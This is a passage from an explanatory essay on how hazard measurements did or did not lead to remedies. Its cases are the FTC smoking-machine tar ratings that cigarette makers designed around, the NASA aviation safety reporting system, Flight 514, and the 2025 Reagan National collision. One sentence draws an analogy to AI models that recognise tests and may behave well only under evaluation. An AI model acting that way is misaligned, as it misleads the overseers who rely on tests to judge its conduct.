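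Taxes have a more predictable effect. Reviews of studies in rich countries find that a 10% price increase lowers consumption by roughly 4%, because some people quit and others smoke less. Doll and Hill had already noted in 1950 that many people cut down a great deal after Britain sharply raised its tobacco duty in 1947, but often went back to their old habits within months.

Comprehensive advertising bans seem to reduce smoking, while partial bans seem to do little because companies move their spending to whatever remains legal. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka reached this conclusion in a 2000 study comparing rich countries. Such comparisons can exaggerate the effect of a ban, since countries where people are already turning against smoking are more likely to pass one.

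That problem also makes the treaty hard to judge. In 2019 Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that global cigarette consumption, which had been falling before the treaty, continued to fall at about the same rate after 2003. The World Health Organization estimates that about one adult in five, or 1.2 billion people, still used tobacco in 2024.

It is hard to imagine legislators taxing cigarettes so heavily, or states winning $206 billion, if nobody had shown that smoking kills. The research did not set tax rates or tell governments which bans would work, but much of its effect probably came from making these measures politically possible. Studies that compare the effect of information with that of taxes will tend to miss this.

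## The smoking machine: a standard test that misled

Many smokers who worried about cancer switched to brands with less tar instead of quitting. Tar, the sticky residue of the particles in smoke, contains many of the substances that cause cancer. The tar figures in cigarette advertisements came from a machine. From 1966 to 2008, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, accepted that machine's readings as adequate support for a company's claims.

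### Why the FTC adopted the test

In the 1950s manufacturers advertised tar figures with no standard way of measuring tar. Peeler's official history, *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, describes a "tar derby" of claims that nobody could compare. The companies agreed in 1960 to stop making them. In 1966 the Public Health Service said that less tar probably meant less harm, which was reasonable, since heavier smokers had more lung cancer and tar caused tumours in mice. The FTC then let companies advertise tar and nicotine figures again if they used one test, the Cambridge Filter method, and made no health claims.

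The machine takes a puff of 35 millilitres, lasting two seconds, once a minute. It smokes an unfiltered cigarette until 23 millimetres remain, and a filter cigarette until 3 millimetres before the paper that wraps the filter. A pad traps the smoke particles, and the laboratory reports the tar and nicotine in milligrams. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), industry researchers chose the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size.

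The FTC knew that people smoke differently from a machine and from each other, and it said in 1967 that the test was not meant to determine how much tar any human smoker inhaled. Like the 1926 committee on leaded gasoline, it stated the main limit of its evidence at the start, and the public mostly overlooked that limit.

### How the readings fell

The average American cigarette, weighted by sales, yielded about 37 milligrams of tar in 1954, 21.6 in 1968 and 12.0 in 1997. Manufacturers lowered the yield in several ways. Faster-burning paper reduced the number of puffs, because the machine puffs at fixed intervals. A longer wrapper around the filter made the machine stop earlier, leaving tobacco that a person could still smoke.

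The most important change was ventilation. Manufacturers made rings of tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff drew in air along with the smoke. In 32 American brands that researchers tested in the 1990s, air from these holes made up between 0% and 83% of a puff. The tobacco had changed much less. Cigarettes from some brands contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams of nicotine, though the machine collected only 0.1 milligrams from them. The average content for American brands was 10.2 milligrams.

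Let *V* be the volume of a puff and *d* the share of it that comes through the holes. The smoker gets *V*(1 − *d*) of undiluted smoke. To get as much smoke as a 35-millilitre puff with no added air would contain, the smoker needs a puff of

*V* = 35/(1 − *d*)

| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
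| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, real smokers took an average puff of 43 millilitres about every 34 seconds. So an ordinary puff on a Marlboro Light nearly cancels the dilution.

Suppose that two cigarette brands are identical except that one has no holes and the other has 40% ventilation. The machine takes ten puffs from each, drawing 350 millilitres of smoke from the first and 210 from the second. If tar is proportional to smoke and the first brand is rated at 20 milligrams, the second is rated at 12, and its maker can call it "light". A person gets 430 millilitres of smoke from ten 43-millilitre puffs of the first cigarette and 432 from twelve 60-millilitre puffs of the second, which is about 25 milligrams of tar from each.

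Real brands differ in more than their ventilation holes. Marlboro Lights were rated at about 10 milligrams of tar and regular Marlboros at about 16, a wider gap than ventilation alone explains. But when Philip Morris, which makes both, studied Marlboro smokers in 1975, it found they took in no less smoke from the Lights.

### Fingers and lips

Smokers could also cover the holes, which were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end. Most smokers did not know the holes were there. The smoking machine normally left them open.

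The popular explanation that light cigarettes failed because smokers covered the filter holes applies mainly to the lowest-tar brands. Researchers measured carbon monoxide in smokers' breath before and after a cigarette to estimate how much smoke they had inhaled. Carbon monoxide rose more than three times as much when smokers covered the holes of a Carlton with their lips. Covering the holes made no significant difference with two Virginia Slims brands, or with Marlboro Lights in other experiments. Nobody can comfortably take a 206-millilitre puff, so a Carlton smoker who wants more nicotine has a reason to cover the holes, whereas a Marlboro Lights smoker can take slightly bigger puffs.

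Researchers disagree about how often smokers covered the holes. Independent researchers found tar stains suggesting covered holes on more than half of discarded filters from light and ultra-light brands. Industry scientists checked 900 British smokers' filters for traces of saliva and found evidence of covering on 15%, but their method could miss holes covered by fingers or dry lips. Averages across all brands also hide differences between them. In a British American Tobacco study, lip marks extended past the holes on 43% of cigarettes from a 1-milligram brand and 22% of those from a full-strength brand.

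### What reached the smoker

Smokers are addicted to nicotine, so they adjust their puffs to try to keep their intake steady, and they inhale tar along with it. Scientists measure nicotine intake by testing blood or saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine.

Jarvis and colleagues did this with 2,031 smokers in a 1998 survey in England. Brands in the lowest group yielded an average of 0.14 milligrams of nicotine on the machine, and brands in the highest group yielded 0.91, or 6.5 times as much. Smokers of the lowest group took in an estimated 1.17 milligrams per cigarette, and smokers of the highest took in 1.31, only 12% more. However, these people had chosen their own brands, and those who needed little nicotine may have chosen weak ones. The survey therefore could not show what happens when someone switches.

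Researchers have also asked smokers to switch to cigarettes with lower machine readings. They express compensation as a percentage, where 100% means that nicotine intake stays the same and 0% means that it falls in proportion to the machine reading. In the larger long-term experiments, compensation was about 80%. Halving the machine reading then multiplies intake by 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87, so the smoker gets about 13% less nicotine instead of 50% less. The National Cancer Institute concluded that compensation appeared complete among people who switched on their own, though it had only two studies of them.

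The ratio of tar to nicotine that a cigarette delivers depends on how people smoke it as well as on the brand. The standard machine test measured a lower ratio in weaker brands, so defenders of low-tar brands could still hope that smokers got less tar with the same nicotine. But in Canadian tests, ultra-light cigarettes had almost the same ratio as light ones once the machine took larger, more frequent puffs and researchers taped over half the ventilation holes.

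### Disease and belief

In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups of researchers found less lung cancer among smokers of filtered or lower-tar cigarettes. If these cigarettes were reducing the risk, the national death rate from lung cancer should eventually have fallen as more people smoked them. Instead it kept rising, and among white men it did not peak until 1990.

The American Cancer Society followed two large groups, starting more than twenty years apart. Smokers in the later group used brands with much lower tar ratings, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers accounted for how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how many years they had smoked.

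The National Cancer Institute gave two reasons the early studies might have misled people. Smokers who choose low-tar brands tend to worry more about their health, so more of them may later have quit or cut down without the researchers knowing. Some people also smoke more cigarettes after switching, and a study that compares only people who smoke the same number a day leaves out that extra harm.

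The review concluded that the evidence did not show any public health benefit from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. The reviewers acknowledged that this did not prove there was no benefit. They put the burden of proof on anyone claiming one, because a smoker who believes a false claim may put off quitting. They also did not settle the risk to younger people who had smoked only low-tar brands.

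Smokers paid attention to the labels: in a 1994 survey reported by Weinstein (2001) in *Public Understanding of Risk and Reasons for Smoking Low-Yield Products*, 95% of regular smokers were at least somewhat certain whether their brand was regular, light or ultra-light. Only 16% of current smokers and 22% of former smokers called "light" a meaningless advertising term. Three years after the National Cancer Institute's review, Cummings (2004) wrote in *Are Smokers Adequately Informed* that many smokers still did not realise that switching to low-tar or filtered cigarettes left the danger unchanged.

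The machine's figures falsely reassured these people, and probably led some smokers to put off the real remedy, quitting. Companies aimed low-tar brands at people who were thinking of quitting, and many switched instead. How many would otherwise have quit is hard to say, and the National Cancer Institute claims only that the marketing may have discouraged quitting.

### What the comparison was worth

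The FTC defended the test by arguing that a uniform method let people compare brands. Someone who smoked both in the same way would take in half as much tar from a 10-milligram cigarette as from a 20-milligram one. In 2008 Philip Morris warned that the tar derby might return without a standard.

The tar derby was a real problem, and the uniform test stopped each company from choosing its own method. But people smoked brands with low tar ratings harder than other brands, so the test's error was largest for the brands that looked safest. If they had drawn, say, 30% more smoke than the machine from every brand, the ranking would still have been useful.

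The ranking could fail even when people smoked two brands identically. In 1994 a scientist at R.J. Reynolds compared cigarettes with two kinds of filter opening, holes and slots. Under the standard settings, both yielded 0.11 milligrams of nicotine. With 50-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds, those with holes yielded 0.53 milligrams and those with slots 0.67. The difference appeared with one blend of tobacco but not another, so a shopper could not have corrected for it.

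A precise, repeatable test is most misleading when it does not resemble real use and manufacturers can design the product to score well on it. The machine may have ranked the plain cigarettes of the 1930s fairly well, even though it did not smoke like a person, because nobody had designed them to score low. If a test closely resembles use, a manufacturer can improve the score only by making a better product. AI models that recognise tests raise a similar worry, because their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to use.

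More realistic machine settings would have helped, but no fixed setting can reproduce how people change their puffs to suit the cigarette. Cotinine tests avoid this problem by measuring what smokers take in.

### How the test lost its standing

The first serious challenge to the test came from a tobacco company. Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette, rated at 1 milligram of tar in 1981, had a filter with plastic channels that carried air straight to the mouth. Competitors complained that smokers' lips crushed or covered the channels, and the FTC withdrew the rating and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. In court, Brown & Williamson argued that the whole system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The judge disagreed, because the test was presented only as a way to compare cigarettes smoked in the same way.

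In 1983, before the judge ruled, the FTC also asked for comments on compensation. Three health charities said the test had serious problems, while Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds said compensation was irrelevant to the test. The FTC kept it, partly because the early studies still suggested that low-tar cigarettes had reduced lung cancer deaths.

The companies knew more than they told the FTC. A 1977 British American Tobacco document contains the question "should we 'cheat' smokers by 'cheating' League Tables?", meaning the published rankings of brands by tar. A Philip Morris employee argued in 1974 that the company had no moral duty to tell the FTC that some people got more tar than the rating, because the government obviously knew that smokers vary their intake. The government did know that, but in her 2006 ruling against the companies, Judge Kessler found that they had not disclosed the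 full extent of what they knew about compensation. She also found that they had recognised internally that low-tar cigarettes were no less harmful, yet marketed them as safer to keep people smoking.

The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2008), scientists now agreed that the figures were unlikely to help people choose and likely to mislead them. Of 36 comments on the proposal, 27 supported it, and the four largest American manufacturers opposed it. The FTC had never required companies to publish tar figures and had never defined "light". But advertisements that cited the "FTC method" implied official approval, which made it harder for the agency to warn people not to trust the numbers. Scientists had not agreed on a replacement test, but the FTC decided not to wait for one.

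Kessler had also ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light", and the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration banned those words. *Scientific Standards for Studies on Modified Risk Tobacco Products* (National Academies, 2012) says the law also calls for tests of how consumers understand the label on any tobacco product sold as less risky, to show that the label will not make them think the product is safer than it is.

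## Aviation: incident reports and near-miss counts

A cigarette company could profit from a test that made its product look safe, but an airline has much less to gain from hiding a danger, because a crash kills its customers and staff. Still, the pilots and air traffic controllers who see a danger first may keep quiet if they could lose their licences for reporting it. After a crash in 1974, the US government set up a system to protect people who report dangers.

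### Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds stopped landings there. The crew diverted to Dulles, Washington's other large airport. They were 44 miles out at 7,000 feet when a controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. The captain had the approach chart, a printed diagram of the route down to the runway, and announced that 1,800 feet was "the bottom".

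The chart's overhead view showed that planes had to stay above 3,400 feet until about 18 miles from the airport. Its side view covered only the last six miles and gave 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot limit but decided it did not apply because the controller had cleared him for the approach. The plane hit a mountain 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

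The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the pilots had expected the controller to mention any altitude limit they needed, while the controller had expected the pilots to keep clear of the ground themselves. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), another crew that received a similar clearance shortly before the crash asked for a safe altitude and landed normally.

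About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake as the TWA crew, descending to 1,800 feet too soon on the same approach. They narrowly missed the mountain and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the chart after landing. They reported it because United had started a programme that January that let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

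United investigated and contacted the Dulles control tower, which belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. The airline believed afterward that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the planes on radar when they had time. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. United therefore made no recommendations to the FAA and only reminded its crews to check minimum altitudes.

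The chart test was weak evidence. Even if ten pilots had all read the chart correctly, the true misreading rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. The pilots in the test also weren't reading the chart in turbulence after an unexpected diversion.

NASA, the American space agency, now runs the reporting system and usually attributes its creation to a gap in communication. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting*, a presentation for pilots, says that in 1974 United had no way to share its near miss with TWA. That is roughly true of the pilots, but the FAA had known about the confusion for years. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970, calling the situation potentially disastrous, and the FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings, but it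 cancelled the notice the following June, and the confusion continued. The NTSB listed the FAA's slowness as a contributing cause of the crash.

So a better reporting system might have warned TWA's crews, but the regulator had already received a warning and had not fixed the problem. After the crash, it quickly required controllers to state altitude limits and changed their radar software to warn them when a plane strayed from its assigned altitude. It also ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane is approaching the ground too fast.

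The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a page of lessons from the crash, calls the order requiring ground proximity warning systems the most significant change that followed. Engineers had already developed these devices, and the NTSB thought one would have prevented the crash. The FAA credits the devices and their successors with helping to cut the rate at which crews fly working planes into the ground from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

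### How a report travels

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report problems directly to the agency, but it soon concluded that they would speak more freely to someone else. NASA agreed that August to collect the reports instead, and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants people who file reports limited protection from penalties, while NASA, which cannot punish pilots, handles the reports.

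Anyone can file a report, online or by post. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports filed in February 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, flight attendants 1,302 and controllers 266.

In one report, a pilot at Los Angeles International Airport described a concrete area beside runway 25L that looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it could run off the runway.

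Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, as well as active and retired pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people or companies involved, combine reports of the same event, and eventually destroy the originals.

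The returned strip may later protect the pilot. The FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same event from another source and open a case. If it finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), however, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
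- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event, or of the day when he or she knew or should have known about the violation.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has managed it.

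If a report describes a hazard that someone should look into, the analysts issue an alert. They sent the Los Angeles report to the airport's manager in January 2023 as a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent kind of alert. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so the airport had to decide whether to act.

The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel structure and could not be removed. It had already painted the area green with a yellow X, and the markings met official standards. But it accepted that pilots might not see them clearly in bad weather, and promised to repaint the X larger and closer to the runway. One pilot's report was enough to prompt this small fix. Because repainting was cheap, the airport did not need to know how often crews had mistaken the concrete for a taxiway.

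Many alerts get no reply. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account, records 130 alerts and 108 responses in the programme's first three months. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and 939 responses, or 42%. These figures give only a rough idea of what the alerts achieve, because a reply does not always mean a fix and an airport may fix a problem without replying.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be useful, because researchers and airlines can search a public database of them and NASA prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. NASA also says the reports considerably influenced a 1981 rule that bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that the number of accidents prevented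 is "unknowable".

Britain began a similar scheme in 1982. American railways, hospitals and fire services later adopted versions of the idea, and some people now propose one for AI.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (1997)* describes a rise in reports from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, and NASA received 106,087 in 2023. Meanwhile, flying became much safer. Figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation put a passenger's risk of dying at one in 350,000 in 1968–77 and, most recently, at one in 13.7 million. Traffic growth alone cannot explain why reports and safety both increased so much. People had also become more willing to report.

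Let *N* be the number of dangerous events in a year and *q* the share of them that somebody reports. If each event produces at most one report, the number of reports, *R*, is

*R* = *Nq*

Suppose planes stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times a year and crews report 5% of these events to NASA, which receives 50 reports. The next year, an easier form raises the share to 10%. NASA then receives 100 reports, twice as many, even though there were 1,000 events in both years.

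The count can even move in the wrong direction. If better training had cut the events to 700 in the second year, there would still have been 70 reports, 40% more than the year before, even though flying had become safer. Or suppose that an airline disciplines a pilot who reported a mistake, and the share of events reported falls to 2.5%. Reports drop from 50 to 25, and managers may take this as an improvement, although flying is no safer and the airline has made it harder to learn about the next hazard.

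To work out the number of incidents, *N*, from the number of reports, *R*, an analyst needs to know the fraction reported, *q*, which the reports don't contain. This fraction seems to have jumped in 2009, when NASA began receiving copies of reports from a new confidential programme for air traffic controllers. Rosenkrans (2012) writes in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that controllers filed far more reports than before. The obvious explanation is that the programme made them more willing to report, not that they were making more mistakes.

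The true number of events can also change because people fly more or less. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. That drop doesn't measure how dangerous each flight was, which analysts would need to calculate by dividing the true number of events by the number of flights.

Comparing different kinds of event is also unreliable. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed their mistake has more reason to send NASA a report within ten days than one whose mistake went unobserved, so the database may contain too many of the errors that other people can see. Nobody can report a danger they did not notice. If Flight 514 had cleared the mountain in cloud, its crew might have landed without knowing how close they had come to hitting it.

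Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who helped build the system, warned against using it to calculate rates. Koteskey quotes him as saying that its value lay in careful study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, notes that people often treat the database as statistically valid anyway.

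If analysts have removed duplicates and the accounts are accurate, 50 reports establish a minimum of 50 events. Reports can also explain why something happened. The United pilots could say that crews took "cleared" to mean that the altitude limits no longer applied, which a count of low approaches at Dulles would not have shown.

### Flight data and the safety team

Airlines can fill some of these gaps with flight-data monitoring. They copy the data recorded on ordinary flights and use software to look for warning signs, such as an unusually steep descent. This does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, and the airline knows how many flights it has checked, so it can calculate a rate. But the software finds only what it is programmed to detect, and the data can show that a plane was too low without showing why the crew thought this was safe.

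Accident investigators can examine a flight in much more detail. For Flight 514 they had the cockpit recording, flight data, the chart, witnesses and years of letters to the FAA. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it could also criticise the regulator. But investigators study few flights, usually after people have died.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) tried to use all this evidence more systematically. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) reports that a White House commission set up in 1996 called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The FAA, airlines and manufacturers then formed the team to work out what was causing fatal accidents and which changes would prevent the most deaths. Airlines adopt its recommendations voluntarily.

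The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures risk in "full planeloads". Each crash counts as the fraction of people on board who were killed, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents to American airliners that killed people or destroyed the plane, which add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the fatality risk of American commercial flying fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It attributes the fall to the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

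Risk was also falling before CAST existed. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 750,000 in 1978–87 to one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, roughly halving each decade. If the American risk would also have halved without CAST, it would have dropped from 100 to 50, but it dropped to 17. On that assumption, the team and other new measures cut the remaining risk by about two-thirds.

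That estimate is rough because America may not follow the world trend. American airlines also have so few fatal crashes that one more or one fewer can noticeably change the result. The average is about 0.6 full planeloads a year, or 13.9 in 23 years.

Nobody can say how much of the 83% came from incident reports. CAST began by studying past accidents, and only later put more weight on finding new risks in shared safety data, including voluntary reports. NHTSA (2016), a document from the American road safety agency about what it could learn from aviation, says that voluntary reporting contributed significantly to the airlines' record but does not put a number on the contribution.

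Private flying gives some reason to doubt that incident reports are enough to improve safety. FLYING's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* reports that the airlines' fatal accident rate fell by 74% under CAST, but that a similar committee for private and other non-airline flying produced no significant improvement. Private pilots also send many reports to the same NASA system. A likely reason for the difference is that an airline can retrain all its pilots and re-equip all its planes, while thousands of private owners each have to decide for themselves. If so, reports help most where an organisation can act on them.

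### The 2025 collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet was about to land at Reagan National, the Washington airport that Flight 514 had been trying to reach. The helicopter was using Route 4, a published helicopter route that ran close to the approach to runway 33, and should have been no higher than 200 feet.

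Six weeks later the NTSB published counts of earlier close encounters (Michigan Public, 2025). From October 2021 to December 2024 the airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. In that time there were 15,214 "close-proximity events", in which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about 13 a day, or one for every 62 takeoffs and landings. In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

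These counts avoid the main weakness of voluntary reports because investigators could measure the distances from flight records, without waiting for anyone to report an event, and knew the total number of operations. The FAA could have calculated such figures before the crash and watched whether they were rising.

The lack of collisions was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 944,179 operations without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to about one in 315,000 per operation. The airport handled around 290,000 operations a year, so that risk would mean almost one collision a year. The calculation is crude because the risk varied between flights. Many planes, for example, used other runways and never came near Route 4.

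People can dispute how well near misses indicate the risk of a collision. Controllers at the airport often relied on *visual separation*, in which a pilot agrees to watch another aircraft and stay clear of it. If both crews see each other, a pass at 1,400 feet may be under control. But the procedure fails if one pilot loses sight of the other aircraft or looks at the wrong one, and a count of distances cannot show how often that nearly happened. Someone who believed in the procedure could still have taken thousands of uneventful passes as evidence that it worked. The NTSB concluded that controllers had relied on it too much.

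In January 2026 the board met to decide the probable cause. Michigan Public's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, blaming "deep, underlying systemic failures". The NTSB found that the FAA had put the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path, had failed to review its routes and the available data regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce collision risk. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* counts 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Other problems included the workload in the control tower and errors in the Black Hawk's altimeters, which the Army had not warned its pilots about.

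The important number is easier to find after a crash. The FAA collects a huge amount of data, and other airports may have alarming counts that no accident board has examined. Without a comparison to those airports, it is hard to say how unusual 15,214 would have looked in 2024. But the recommendations made before the crash did not depend on hindsight. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* also describes repeated warnings and data that showed a growing risk of collision. The FAA had been slow to act on warnings before Flight 514 as well, though by 2025 it had far better data and a reporting system that had been running for almost fifty years.

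The near-miss counts therefore did not lead to a fix before the crash, and they probably did not delay one either. The agency that received the warnings had the power to move the route but left it in place. NASA's analysts could not have ordered the change, however many reports they received.

After the collision, the FAA restricted helicopter traffic, removed the route, reduced the number of arrivals per hour and assigned more controllers to the tower, according to FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision*. None of these steps needed new technology. The near-miss counts may have helped the NTSB argue for them, since it published the figures along with an urgent call for action, but nobody compiled the counts until after the collision had killed 67 people.

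The NTSB also wants more aircraft to carry a receiver known as ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that many nearby aircraft already broadcast. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* describes this as the final report's main recommendation. The receiver would give crews a way to find each other without looking out of the window, but the NTSB cannot make it compulsory. The FAA or Congress would have to do that.

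## What separated the measurements that led to a remedy

Before the 2025 collision, the FAA left a helicopter route in place despite repeated warnings and years of flight data. In 1978, by contrast, American agencies banned most CFC spray cans because of a chemical calculation. Better evidence does not guarantee faster action, and the dates from the other cases support this.

| Hazard | First credible warning | Decisive measurement | First binding remedy | Most of the harm ended | Years from warning to remedy; to end of most harm |
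|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974, chemical prediction | 1987, flights into the ozone hole | 1978, US spray-can ban; 1987, treaty | Projected for 2040–2066 | 4 (US) or 13 (treaty); 66–92 |
| Leaded gasoline, US | 1925, Henderson's prediction | 1976–80, national blood survey | 1975, unleaded fuel for new cars | About 2000 | 50; about 75 |
| Smoking, US | 1950, hospital studies | 1954–56, cohort studies | 1971, ban on broadcast advertising | Not yet | 21; over 75 so far |
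| "Light" cigarettes, US | 1983, health charities' objections | 2001, National Cancer Institute review | 2009, ban on the word "light" | Unknown | 26; unknown |
| Unclear approach clearances at Dulles | 1970, TWA's letter to the FAA | 1974–75, crash investigation | Soon after the December 1974 crash | No clear date | 4–5; unknown |
| Helicopter route at Reagan National | By 2024, warnings and flight data | 2025, counts of close encounters | 2025, route removed | 2025, at this airport | At least 1; the same |

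Many of these dates depend on judgement. Counting from Müller's 1939 German study adds 11 years to the delay for smoking, and counting from the FTC's 1967 caveat adds 16 years for light cigarettes. The advertising ban is a doubtful remedy, since smoking rose slightly for a few years afterwards, but the 1966 warning label does not qualify as one at all. Industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the warning, but the harm lasts much longer than the emissions did.

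The most debatable choice is which measurement to call decisive. For CFCs and lead, the measurement that did most to settle the argument came after the first remedy, so it cannot have caused that remedy. Governments began acting on weaker evidence, and stronger evidence later led them to finish the remedy. With smoking, researchers had excellent evidence by 1956, but Congress took another 15 years to ban even broadcast advertisements.

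### Seven explanations and their exceptions

A cheap substitute, perhaps the most obvious explanation for a quick remedy, does not explain every case. Manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, and the ban followed within four years. But the FAA did not move a helicopter route, even though doing so required no new technology. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol when, by Benedick's account, its targets were beyond the best technology available.

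Having few producers can also help, because a regulator can bargain with five companies more easily than with five thousand. This helped with CFCs, where DuPont's change of position mattered a great deal. But having few producers also made it easier for the American tobacco industry to organise a joint defence, because the heads of its main companies could meet in one hotel.

Clear attribution did not produce a strong remedy for smoking. The Public Health Service concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress responded by requiring a warning label on cigarette packs. By contrast, governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole.

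Independent researchers did much of the best work in these histories, but their findings could still be falsely reassuring. The committee that studied leaded gasoline in 1925 used only public money, and its report still helped put the fuel back on sale. Companies with a stake in the results sometimes contributed useful evidence, too. Rival tobacco companies exposed the faulty rating of Barclay cigarettes, and CFC manufacturers paid for ozone research in Antarctica after the British government stopped funding it.

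The 1925 study also doesn't fit the idea that a measurement works if it resembles real exposure. The doctors examined real drivers, but in cities where few cars yet burned leaded gasoline. By contrast, Molina and Rowland's calculation from laboratory data led to a ban.

People in power do not seem to have acted faster when they were in danger themselves. About 80% of British men smoked in 1950, presumably including many ministers and senior officials, and members of Congress regularly fly through Reagan National, the closest airport to the Capitol. By contrast, the EPA's first health rule on lead was largely for the benefit of young children.

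Finally, someone must have the power to act. The Surgeon General lacked that power in 1925, which helps explain why leaded gasoline returned. But the FAA had the authority it needed at both Dulles and Reagan National.

### Comparisons within a single case

Six cases are too few to determine which of seven explanations is right. Seven conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has at most six of those combinations. The cases are also not independent, since two involve the tobacco industry and two involve the FAA. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can find conditions that fit them. The order of events is also easy to get wrong. AI Impacts, for example, lists the Vienna Convention of 1985 as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments signed it two months before Farman's paper appeared.

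Comparisons within one case are more informative because fewer things differ. In 1978, American agencies had the same evidence and the same law for every use of CFCs. They banned CFCs in most spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, but not in refrigerators or foams, where there were no cheap substitutes. This is fairly good evidence that the cost of switching mattered.

Penicillin is a similar example from outside the table. By 1942, scientists had shown in the laboratory that bacteria can become resistant to the drug if they survive small doses. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) reports that Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people would someday buy it in shops and take too little. In 1947, Britain's health minister told Parliament that the government's experts unanimously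 saw grave dangers in unrestricted sales. One member objected that it was a novel step to control a drug that was neither poisonous nor dangerous. Parliament restricted sales anyway, four years before an oral form made it easy for patients to dose themselves.

By 1953, American farmers had found that antibiotics made livestock grow faster. Parliament amended the law to allow penicillin in animal feed, although, as Stewart notes, members seem to have known that this could increase resistance. Sixteen years later, a government-commissioned report called for a partial ban. The hazard and the legislature were the same in 1947 and 1953, but by 1953 farmers stood to gain from wider use. The comparison is imperfect because a different party had come to power.

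The FAA removed the route at Reagan National in 2025 because 67 people had died and nobody at the agency could ignore it any longer. Cost cannot explain the timing, since removing the route would have been no more expensive in 2024.

### Policy windows

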